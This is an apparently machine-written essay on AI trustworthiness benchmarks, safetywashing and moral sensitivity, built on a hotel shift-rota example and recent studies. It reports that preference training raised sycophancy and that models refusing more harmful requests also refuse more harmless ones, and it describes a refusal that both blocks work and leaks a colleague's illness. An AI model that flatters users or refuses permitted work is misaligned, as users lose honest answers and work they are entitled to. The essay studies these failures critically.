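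The weight given to each test can also change which model ranks higher. DecodingTrust's privacy score combines three tests: whether a model reveals email addresses from its training data, whether it reveals personal details from the conversation, and whether it recognizes which topics are private. The paper lists weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but the published totals match equal weights. GPT-3.5 scores higher than GPT-4 under either set of weights. If the second test counts for half and the others for a quarter each, GPT-4 leads by 67.8 to 65.6. That weighting might be right for a company whose chatbot handles customers' bank details.

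*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) scores each of an agent's actions using explicit weights, 0.3 for the agent's adjusted confidence and 0.7 for runtime checks. Users can change both weights. An action with 0.9 for confidence and 0.5 on the checks would score 0.62, or 0.78 if the weights were swapped. A system that blocks actions scoring below 0.7 would therefore block this action under the original weights but allow it under the swapped ones.

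Asking the public how to weight the principles won't produce one answer. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia choose between AI systems that differed in which principles they honoured. Overall, people cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency, but preferences varied by country and by whether the system was for medicine, finance or education. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no specific preference except for responsibility, one of the principles with the fewest measures.

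Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) propose a more mathematical method in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*. They observe that guidelines are broad but offer no way to quantify trustworthiness, while technical tools quantify only parts of it. Their method arranges the European requirements and their components as a network and applies PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. This makes the calculation consistent, but somebody still has to decide how the components connect, which is much the same judgment as choosing weights.

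### From the AI Act to a set of benchmarks

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) bases its tests on the AI Act instead of a list of dimensions. It interprets the Act's demands as technical requirements, chooses benchmarks for each, and tests 12 language models. It finds serious shortcomings in both the models and the benchmarks. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), the suite has about 27 benchmarks, and none of the models fully complied with the Act's requirements. The suite has no technical test for human agency, one of the seven requirements in the European guidelines.

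A benchmark score is far from enough to establish compliance with the Act. The Act sets no numerical minimum for accuracy, so a model can't fail by scoring below one. A score for a model alone also can't show whether a recruitment tool built on it has a competent person in charge. COMPL-AI acknowledges that regulators may also receive confidential information unavailable to outside testers. The suite is better evidence of which requirements lack a good test than of which companies are breaking the law.

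### When training improves one score and worsens another

Separate scores are also useful because the same training can raise one score and lower another. Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two replies, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. The best-known form of this training is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

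*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested four small open models before and after training on human preferences, taking most of its tests from DecodingTrust. The training used a public dataset of about 100,000 comparisons in which people judged replies for general helpfulness and harmlessness. The models first learned to imitate the preferred replies and then learned from the comparisons by either of two common methods.

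On average, the training reduced by 31% the share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise as immoral. But agreement with stereotyped statements rose by 150%, from less than 40% of statements to more than 80%. Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell by 25%, and the models revealed 12% more private information. Toxicity barely changed. (These are relative changes, not percentage points.)

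Li and colleagues suggest that the models became more inclined to agree with users, a tendency called *sycophancy*. That could explain part of the good result on the ethics test as well as the bad one on the stereotype test. Every action in the ethics test was immoral, so the correct answer to whether it was against human morality was always yes. In the stereotype test, the model did badly whenever it said yes. A model that became more likely to say yes would therefore improve on the first test and get worse on the second, even if its understanding of morality and prejudice hadn't changed. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would help to distinguish a greater tendency to agree from a better understanding of morality.

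The privacy result is also open to question. In that test, a user gives the model a private detail, stresses that it must stay private, and then asks for it. Revealing a detail to the person who supplied it is hardly a leak in the usual sense, though the test does measure whether a model follows an earlier instruction.

The largest of the four models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, but no later study seems to have repeated the experiment on them. Large developers also add safety labels and rules that this experiment left out. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, though the warning about general-purpose preferences still seems sound. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared finished models and found that those that refuse more harmful requests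 also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which also supports that warning.

### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise simply because models are getting more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting general capability gains as progress on safety. They tested in three steps how easily this could happen.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
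2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the single weighted sum on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

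| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Bias | 76.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Bias | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy test | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

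Two formulas for the same property can differ in how closely they track accuracy. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and result, gives the first model an error of 0.09 and the second 0.24. In Ren's tests of language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. A company that reported a better Brier score as better calibration could therefore be reporting only an improvement in accuracy.

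Users benefit from a safer model whatever made it safer. Somebody who asks a chatbot about vaccines is better off if it repeats fewer myths, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. This limits what the link between safety tests and capability means for trustworthiness, since reliance depends on how a system behaves and not on who improved it. Ren and colleagues mainly want to know which research makes models safer than they would have become anyway. But their finding still matters to a buyer, because five tests that track capability measure much the same thing, and a high total can hide a model's tendency to flatter its users.

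The wide range of model sizes could also inflate the correlations. The sample ran from a model with half a billion parameters to one more than a hundred times larger. Almost any test that requires careful reading will separate such models, whatever its subject. The correlations could be much weaker among the few leading models a company might choose between.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the newer study of 53 models, partly supports the main claim. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another. The findings held for models from both before and after October 2024. For example, one bias test, BBQ, describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Rankings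 by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

The same study found that safety benchmarks supposed to measure the same thing often rank models differently, which a correlation with capability can't explain. For refusal and bias, the correlations between such benchmarks were frequently near zero or negative. The scoring method predicted the rankings better than the concept being tested did. The benchmarks may still be sound, because bias in a job reference and bias in a quiz answer may be different things. But a buyer learns little from "low bias" on a product sheet that doesn't name the test.

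### Can vague principles still be useful?

Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) gives a general reason to expect these gaps. He argued that AI ethics had copied its principles from medical ethics, but that AI development lacks what makes them work in medicine. Doctors share an aim and owe a duty to their patients. Their profession has a long history of norms and proven ways of applying them, and courts and licensing bodies can punish doctors who break them. An AI developer usually works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of users. Two firms can therefore both endorse fairness but disagree about what it requires. Carroll and colleagues report that Mittelstadt also suspected some principle documents were "virtue-signalling" meant to delay regulation.

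Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined how OpenAI uses such language. Of 424 articles on the company's website from 2015 to mid-2025, only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. Words such as "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Wilfley and colleagues connect this to ethics-washing, in which talk of ethics protects a company's reputation without restricting what it does. But a company that rarely mentions ethics gains little reputation from the word. "Safety" may also be the more useful term if it leads to tests that a model can fail, though word counts don't show whether it does.

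The argument for vague principles is that they let people agree on a goal before anyone can work out all that it requires. Governments with different laws could agree in 2019 that AI should be robust, and lawyers and engineers could then work out what that meant for exam scoring or surgery. A precise rule from 2019 would have fitted the prediction software of the time but suited today's agents badly. Shared principles also give people grounds for complaint. When ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which error rates mattered, neither could dismiss fairness as irrelevant.

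There is evidence that this process works for some principles. The seven European requirements led to articles in the AI Act, and Article 10's rule on stating assumptions about data is far more specific than a call for fairness. Papademas and colleagues count the many tools for fairness and transparency as partial progress from principle to practice. Wilfley and colleagues list bias audits, standard documentation for models and shared technical standards among the benefits, but add that toolkits are often too general to use or too rigid for a particular setting.

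But judging by the 791 measures, the process seems to go furthest for the principles that are easiest to express mathematically. There are 367 measures of fairness and very few of responsibility, and nearly three-quarters of all the measures have no stated way to judge the result. So Mittelstadt seems right that principles *alone* are not enough, and most defenders of vague principles could accept that. The AI Act should supply some of the legal accountability he found missing, but it doesn't give developers anything like a doctor's duty to put the patient first.

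Specifying a principle also doesn't require a numerical measure. UNESCO's rule that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems protects human dignity, and an inspector can check compliance by finding out who makes those decisions.

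## What is moral sensitivity, and do the principles require it?

*Moral sensitivity* is the ability to identify the morally relevant features of a situation and base one's actions on them. An inspector can check UNESCO's rule on life-and-death decisions because those decisions are easy to recognise, but most moral questions at work are smaller and come up during tasks that seem to be about something else.

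Suppose an AI assistant manages the rota for a hotel's twelve receptionists. It can read everyone's availability notes, and it posts each shift swap, with a comment, on a board that all twelve can see. Omar asks it to find somebody for his late shift on Friday. Lena is next in line, but the note she wrote for the manager says "dialysis, Tue and Fri", so the assistant gives the shift to Piotr. If it comments "Lena unavailable (dialysis)" instead of just "Lena unavailable", it reveals to her eleven colleagues that she is seriously ill.

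The rota is correct and the comment is true in both versions, so they would score the same on an accuracy test. Omar didn't mention privacy in his request, so the assistant had to notice that one word in a note mattered to someone who wasn't part of the conversation.

We can say that the assistant "noticed" this without implying that it has a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, separate what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it. In the observable sense, the assistant is sensitive to Lena's illness if the illness affects what it posts in the right way.

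### Rest's four components

The term "moral sensitivity" comes from psychology. In 1983 James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked what has to happen in a person's mind for them to act morally. Most researchers at the time studied moral judgment with tests that asked people to reason about dilemmas, but the scores predicted behaviour only modestly. Rest proposed that judgment was one of four components of moral action. A human clerk who kept the hotel's rota would need all four.

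- **Sensitivity:** the clerk realises that the comment will reach the whole team and that Lena may mind.
- **Judgment:** the clerk concludes that Lena's privacy matters more than Omar's curiosity.
- **Motivation:** the clerk puts that conclusion ahead of other aims, such as staying on good terms with Omar.
- **Character:** the clerk sticks to it when Omar keeps asking.

A failure in any of the four can lead to the wrong comment on the board. Rest did not think people always work through them in this order, but a clerk who never notices the problem cannot judge what to do about it.

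Some evidence suggests that moral sensitivity and moral judgment are separate skills. In the 1980s Muriel Bebeau, Rest and a colleague had dental students listen to recorded conversations with patients and respond as the dentist would, without telling them what the ethical problem was. The students' scores for spotting the problem were only weakly to moderately related to their scores on a standard test of moral judgment. A person's ability to reason well about a dilemma that someone else has described is therefore poor evidence that they would have noticed it unaided.

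In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea for research on language models. They define moral sensitivity as the capacity to identify morally relevant features in noisy, unfiltered information. Their example is a passer-by who finds an injured person in the street and immediately treats the injury as important, but not the day of the week or the person's clothes. They count moral sensitivity as one of five parts of moral competence. The others are weighing the features, explaining why each matters, combining them into a conclusion, and recognising what information is missing. At the hotel, the missing information might be whether Lena has already told her colleagues.

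Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, call sensitivity the foundation of the other moral abilities, because good reasoning can't help a system that has missed the relevant facts. Their definition also requires the system to base its actions on the morally relevant features it identifies, although later in the paper they mention only identifying them. Rest would have put much of what is involved in acting on those features under motivation and character.

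An assistant might list Lena's medical privacy when asked what is morally relevant about the swap, and then post "dialysis" on the board anyway. It would be sensitive on the narrow definition but not on the wide one. A hotel needs an assistant that meets the wide definition, because its staff will read whatever the assistant posts.

### Judgment, harmlessness, refusal and emotion

The assistant could also answer a direct question of *moral judgment* correctly and still get the comment wrong. If someone asks it whether it is wrong to reveal a colleague's illness without her consent, it will probably say yes. But that question already mentions the illness, the colleague and the lack of consent, while in the rota task the assistant has to notice them itself.

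*Harmlessness* describes results, and a system can achieve it without any moral sensitivity. If the hotel removes the comment box, the assistant can't expose anybody on the board. But saying nothing can also do harm, for instance when a swap leaves the night shift without a trained first-aider and nobody is told. Noticing the relevant facts doesn't guarantee a harmless result either, since a blackmailer reading Lena's note would also notice the word "dialysis".

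Refusing can even cause the harm it was meant to prevent. If the model tells Omar, "I can't arrange this swap because it involves a colleague's medical information," it reveals most of what Lena wanted to keep private, and the shift still has nobody to cover it. A refusal triggered by the word "medical" is little evidence that the model has identified whose interests are at stake, even though refusing often may make it look careful on a safety test.

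*Detecting emotion* is also different from moral sensitivity. Omar may write that he is desperate because his daughter is ill, and the assistant may reply with great warmth. Lena's note is three or four flat words, and software that looks for distress would find none in it. Rest treated empathy as part of how moral sensitivity works in people, so the two are related. But a language model's sympathetic tone can mislead. Freire and colleagues use the term *linguistic pareidolia* for a reader's impression that fluent, responsive text comes from an understanding mind, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Omar might think the assistant considerate even though Lena's diagnosis is on the board.

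### Autonomy and sensitivity as two axes

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen applied the idea of moral sensitivity to machines. They placed technologies on two axes. *Autonomy* is how much a system does without a person directing it, and *ethical sensitivity* is how far it can respond to morally relevant facts.

A gun with a childproof catch is low on both autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Its design reflects a moral concern, but the designer did all the thinking. Wallach and Allen call this *operational morality*. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but very little ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program that advised doctors on dilemmas such as a patient's refusal of treatment, had some ethical sensitivity but almost no autonomy, since it only gave advice. Wallach and Allen use *functional morality* for the broad middle ground, where a system can itself assess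 some of what is morally significant about its actions. They considered full moral agency, at the top of both axes, a distant prospect.

The hotel's assistant becomes more or less autonomous whenever the manager changes its permissions. If it only drafts comments, the manager can delete "dialysis" before anyone else sees it. If it posts them directly, nobody can catch the word first, so the hotel relies much more on the assistant's moral sensitivity, even though the model is the same.

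The need for moral sensitivity depends on how varied a system's situations are as well as on how freely it acts, so it does not always rise with autonomy. People accept autopilots that have almost none, because engineers can list in advance most of what matters in keeping an aircraft level. An assistant that reads free text encounters facts its designers never thought of. The question has become more pressing with language models because people now use them for almost any task that involves text.

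### What the documents say about ethics

None of the documents on trustworthy AI lists moral sensitivity, or anything with a similar name, as a property a system should have, but a document could require it in other words. The 2019 European guidelines are the natural place to look for such a requirement, because "ethical" is one of their three components of trustworthy AI.

In those guidelines, "ethical" mostly describes what people do. The glossary defines ethical AI as the development, deployment and use of AI in a way that complies with ethical norms. The expert group (AI HLEG) also includes education among its recommended non-technical methods, to foster an "ethical mind-set" in those who make, use or are affected by the systems. In the earlier draft, the group similarly wrote of ensuring an "ethical purpose" and warned that a lack of technical mastery can cause harm "even with good intentions",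 presumably those of the developers.

Two passages come closer to requiring moral sensitivity. The first is in the European Commission's summary of the requirement on societal and environmental well-being, which states that AI systems "should take into account the environment, including other living beings". Grammatically, this duty falls on the system, but the surrounding sentences concern sustainability and social impact, which developers assess when they design a product. It would be a stretch to read the passage as requiring software to notice a colleague's illness.

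The second passage, under technical methods, describes a system as a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. Developers should build the system so that, at the sensing step, it recognises everything in its environment that it needs to in order to keep to the requirements. Privacy is one of those requirements, so for the rota assistant the passage would cover the word "dialysis". This is very nearly moral sensitivity, but limited to the matters on the group's list. However, the group offers it as one method of meeting the requirements, so a developer who meets them in another way has still followed the guidelines.

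UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence gives institutions the job of noticing moral issues. It calls on governments to introduce ethical impact assessments, in which people identify a system's benefits and risks, and to encourage organisations to consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer. It also states that ethical responsibility for decisions based on an AI system must always rest ultimately with people or organisations. An impact assessment at the hotel might well reveal that availability notes contain medical details. But it would take place before the assistant went into service, so the people conducting it would have to predict the kind of note Lena might write.

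ISO and IEC's technical report on ethical and societal concerns, TR 24368 (2022), covers much of the same material for engineers. It summarises several schools of moral philosophy and lists themes such as fairness, privacy, professional responsibility and human control of technology, but it is not meant to recommend a particular set of values. Professional responsibility, the theme closest to moral sensitivity, applies to human professionals rather than AI systems.

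### Could the requirement be implied?

A document implicitly requires something if its stated demands can't be met without it. The most obvious demand that might require moral sensitivity is preventing harm. The European principle protects mental wellbeing and human dignity, and the comment about Lena harms both, but the hotel can prevent that harm without a morally sensitive assistant. It can remove the comment box, or store medical reasons where the assistant can't read them and show it only the hours when Lena is free. The second option is arguably better than sensitivity, because the assistant can't reveal information it never receives.

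Such precautions work when somebody has foreseen the problem. But they have a drawback, because an assistant that doesn't know about the dialysis can't deliberately avoid giving Lena an exhausting early shift the next morning. The precautions are also hard to apply to a general assistant with access to a whole inbox, where any message might contain a private fact. So the duty to prevent harm implies moral sensitivity only for systems that face more kinds of situations than their makers can plan for.

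Fairness seems to require moral sensitivity too, because somebody has to decide which similarities between people matter. Suppose the assistant offers the best shifts to whoever has turned down the fewest swaps. Lena's illness leads her to turn one down nearly every Friday, so she drops to the bottom of the list. An assistant that noticed the connection could leave those refusals out of the count.

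In most fairness audits, however, people have already decided whom to compare and how, and the software doesn't need to understand their reasons. An auditor could find the fault in the hotel's rule by comparing the shifts of staff with and without medical appointments. Fairness therefore requires moral sensitivity from someone, but the system itself needs it only when it makes those decisions.

The best argument that the principles implicitly require moral sensitivity starts with the assistant's discretion. If the hotel lets the assistant decide what to post, whether the hotel respects Lena's privacy depends on those decisions. The documents mostly address this by limiting the assistant's discretion through human oversight. But a manager can't read every comment, so the hotel would probably ask the assistant to forward the difficult ones.

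Oversight of that kind depends on the assistant recognising which cases are difficult. Suppose it handles 400 swaps a month, eight of which touch on something private, and the manager sees only those it flags. If it flags two of the eight, the other six reach the board without review, however conscientious the manager is. The assistant would have handled 394 of the 400 swaps properly, or 98.5%, but missed three-quarters of the cases that the oversight was meant to catch.

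A fixed rule could do some of the flagging. A filter for medical words would catch "dialysis", but it would miss "St Anne's, 1 to 5", which anyone who knows the hospital would understand. The manager could also check a random sample, but that would reveal the problem too late for Lena.

This argument is fairly strong, because every document includes human oversight in some form, but it doesn't show that the documents require moral sensitivity in general. An organisation can comply by leaving discretionary decisions to its staff, as UNESCO requires for life-and-death decisions. The documents do imply that if an organisation relies on a system to decide which cases a person should see, the system must be able to recognise those cases.

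### The machine ethics tests

Test suites for language models mention ethics more directly. In DecodingTrust's *machine ethics* category, Wang and colleagues test "commonsense moral recognition" in four ways.

1. The model judges actions from two existing benchmarks. ETHICS consists of short written scenarios, and Jiminy Cricket takes its actions from text adventure games.
2. The model judges immoral actions again after a jailbreaking prompt.
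3. The testers add an evasive sentence to an immoral action, for instance one that calls it unintentional.
4. The testers vary the action, such as whether it harms the person who does it or somebody else, and how severely, to find the conditions under which recognition fails.

TrustLLM divides machine ethics differently, into three parts. In the tests of *implicit ethics*, the model judges whether a described action is right or wrong. In the tests of *explicit ethics*, it is given a situation and two courses of action. It should choose the better one if there is a clear answer, but if the choice is a real dilemma, TrustLLM scores how often the model declines to choose. The third part, *awareness*, includes recognising people's emotions and seeing things from another person's perspective, which is the closest either suite comes to Rest's first component.

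The evasive sentences and varied actions do test a relevant skill, which is telling excuses that matter from ones that don't. But in nearly all of these tests, the question gives the model the thing it has to judge. The hotel case would become an item such as "I told my colleagues about Lena's illness without asking her." Whoever wrote that sentence has already found the morally relevant fact and left out the rest of the rota. A high score is evidence that a model would agree the comment was wrong once somebody pointed it out.

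Scoring a system on its verdicts can also reward it for repeating people's moral mistakes. Kilov and colleagues compare this with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. They also cite work in which researchers reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise argue that existing evaluations put too much weight on whether the verdict is right. They want testers to move from curated scenarios to unfiltered information.

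### From performance to competence

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap for better tests in *Nature*. It is based on a distinction between *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence*, producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A rota assistant that never gives reasons performs well in Lena's case without being competent. The distinction matters most when a system is used in a new situation, and Haas and colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that good performance will continue at scale.

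A paper in *Nature* identifies three obstacles to testing moral reasoning in AI models. One is the *facsimile problem*, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises this way: a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Training data includes the standard dilemmas and centuries of commentary on them, so testers need new cases that work against the model's tendency to give the expected answer.

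Another obstacle is that many considerations can bear on one case, and context changes which of them count. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a magazine of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors teaches, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but not when it keeps a surprise party secret, and it doesn't matter whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The roadmap therefore recommends test questions whose details can be swapped, some morally relevant and some not. A test for the hotel might look like this.

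| Change to the case | Should the comment about Lena change? |
|---|---|
| The swap is on Tuesday instead of Friday | No |
| Omar's message is angry instead of polite | No |
| Lena's note says "choir practice, ask me about tickets!" | Yes, the reason can appear |
| Lena has asked the manager to tell the team about her treatment | Yes, the reason can appear |
| Only the manager can see the comment | Yes, the reason can appear |

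An assistant that always writes "unavailable" gets the first two rows right and the last three wrong. One that always gives the reason gets the last three right but exposes Lena in the original case. Only an assistant whose comments depend on the relevant facts gets every row right. Testers also have to vary the wording and format, because these can change a model's answer. The roadmap cites research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

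The remaining obstacle is *pluralism*. Moral expectations differ between professions and cultures, and a better-designed question can't remove the disagreement. In some workplaces, colleagues would expect to hear that Lena was ill so that they could help, and would find the secrecy cold. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Such tests would help with the table's last column, which reflects one view of medical privacy, but somebody would still have to decide whose expectations apply in a hotel with staff from nine countries.

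### What developers ask of their own models

The companies that build the models have gone further than the public bodies, at least in what they publish. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Lena's note is one such situation, since nobody told the assistant what to do about medical reasons.

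Care is one of the five values in the revised Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. "Those affected" would include Lena, although she isn't the user. By contrast, a new subsection on considering context concerns the intentions and preferences of the people giving instructions, who at the hotel are Omar and the manager. So the Spec does call for something like moral sensitivity, under another name and as part of one value.

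OpenAI is more wary about what a model should do with its moral observations. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants models to follow a chain of command, because otherwise OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI is objecting to models that pick which instructions to obey, so a model could still notice a problem and raise it. If the manager had ordered the assistant to post every reason in full, the assistant could ask whether the manager meant to include Lena's treatment.

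The revision may not have changed much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same answer. Such examples are a poor way to teach sensitivity, because a model can answer them correctly without detecting the one fact that would decide a harder case.

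Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closest to explicitly requiring moral sensitivity. Anthropic hopes that Claude will respond intuitively to a wide range of considerations and weigh them sensibly during a task, and it values this practical skill above ability in moral theory. The constitution generally favors judgment over fixed rules, and it asks Claude to consider the interests of people who are affected but aren't giving it instructions. However, Claude should prioritize not undermining human oversight, and when it has doubts about a task, it should usually raise them or decline instead of taking drastic steps.

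These statements describe what a company wants, and publishing them doesn't make a model behave that way. They also settle in advance much of what will count as morally relevant. *Governing AI through character*, an analysis of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term *moral compression* for turning varied moral languages and disagreements into a portable principle, label, score or ordered list. Compression makes training possible, since a company can rank examples against a principle, but it also fixes which disagreements the model may act on. Claude may disagree openly or refuse a harmful request, while Anthropic classes some other forms of disagreement as misalignment. Anthropic makes many of the underlying judgments when it chooses the principles, prompts and thresholds, and the hotel's receptionists have no part in those choices.

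## How morally sensitive are current AI models?

Language models are good at finding the moral considerations in short stories written to contain them. Researchers disagree about how well models do with messier material, where moral sensitivity (the ability to identify what matters morally and act on it) would be most useful. Most experiments from 2025 and early 2026 gave discouraging results. In July 2026, a team behind one of those results published a much larger test and reached a more optimistic conclusion.

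### When nobody points out what matters

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues compared six models with lay people in two experiments. The first used 12 short moral cases from published collections. For each case, the models and the lay people completed five tasks, each covering one part of moral competence as the team defined it, from identifying the relevant features to recognising missing information. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

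The second experiment used 12 new cases based on an unpublished collection, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. A new group of 586 people compared the answers.

From these choices, the team calculated a score β for each model, with the lay answers fixed at zero. The chance that an assessor prefers a model's answer to the lay answer is then

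$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

The table converts the scores for the first task, identifying the relevant features, into these chances.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

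Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly better than the lay participants to clearly worse. The models had less trouble with the later tasks. Even in the second experiment, none did significantly worse than the lay participants at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. This fits Rest's view that noticing a moral issue and judging it are separate skills.

The researchers used only the best of the handful of lay answers they had collected for each case, so these answers were better than typical ones. But they did this in both experiments, so it can't explain why the models did worse in the second. Unlike the old cases, the new ones were unfamiliar, neutrally worded and cluttered, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The assessors may also have been poor judges of moral analysis. They rated professional philosophers no higher than lay people, although lay people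 may be as good as philosophers at everyday cases.

A larger study, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025), measured how often models miss moral content in about 35,000 tweets and 18,000 Reddit comments. Human annotators had marked which texts expressed concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity, the five categories of moral foundations theory in psychology. With a simple prompt, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI missed 15% to 41% of the texts with any moral content. The study's headline miss rates of 58% to 90% cover only loyalty and sanctity.

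Even the lower range probably overstates the problem. A text counted as moral if even one annotator labelled it moral, so some of the "missed" texts were ones that most annotators considered neutral. The miss rate also depends heavily on the prompt. With a more elaborate prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 2% of the moral Reddit comments, down from 18%, but it also labelled 79% of the neutral comments as moral, up from 37%. The new prompt seems mainly to have made the model more likely to label any comment moral, rather than better at distinguishing moral comments from neutral ones. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on the annotators' labels balanced the two kinds of error better.

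Many of these texts also express a moral attitude openly, for instance by calling something sacred or unfair. The hotel receptionist's note, "dialysis, Tue and Fri", contains no moral language, so a model could do well on the tweets and still miss why the note matters morally.

### Distraction and unstable verdicts

A morally sensitive system also has to ignore morally irrelevant details. People aren't always good at this. In some psychology experiments, they were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in language models.

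They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but irrelevant to the moral questions. One text described a picnic, for example, and another a foul smell. The team added the texts and images to questions from existing moral tests and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. They tested the texts on GPT-4.1 and three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

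In dilemmas where both options broke a moral rule, the texts shifted the probability of a model's choice by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. When one option was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose it. Unpleasant texts also made Gemma 3 4B 48 points more likely to call other people's behaviour wrong.

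The unpleasantness of the texts caused only part of this effect. In the clear-cut cases, unpleasant texts reduced the probability of the right choice by at most 9 points more than neutral texts did, so at least 21 points of Llama's 30-point drop must have come from adding any text at all. Gemma's shift did depend on the mood of the text, since neutral texts moved it slightly in the opposite direction.

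A change in probability doesn't always change the answer, because a model whose probability for an option falls from 95% to 70% still favours that option. The effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1 than for the small models. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and neither did letting one small model, Qwen3 4B, reason before answering. In its reasoning, Qwen3 treated a text about an untidy roommate as a clue to the user's mood. This is somewhat understandable, because the prompt joined the text to the moral question with the word "Later", as if both had happened to the same person.

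A model may also give different verdicts on the same case, so researchers need to know how often this happens before they attribute a changed verdict to noise in the input. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models decided who was at fault in the original posts and then in altered versions.

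| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs that did not all agree) | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A cue about blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The narration, for example from "I" to "the main person" | 24.3% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
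| The place of the instructions in the prompt | 22.5% |
| The answer format, from fixed labels to free advice | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits had little effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. This slightly understates the effect, because they measured inconsistency across three identical runs, which have more chances to disagree than the single run they made on each edited post. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after trivial edits, but its three identical runs disagreed in only 3.9% of cases. The effect is still small compared with the others in the table.

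The effect of changing the narration is harder to interpret. The events stay the same, but "the main person" sounds more distant than "I", and a reader might judge that person's intentions differently, as the researchers acknowledge. They also adapted the models' instructions to each version, which may have contributed to the effect.

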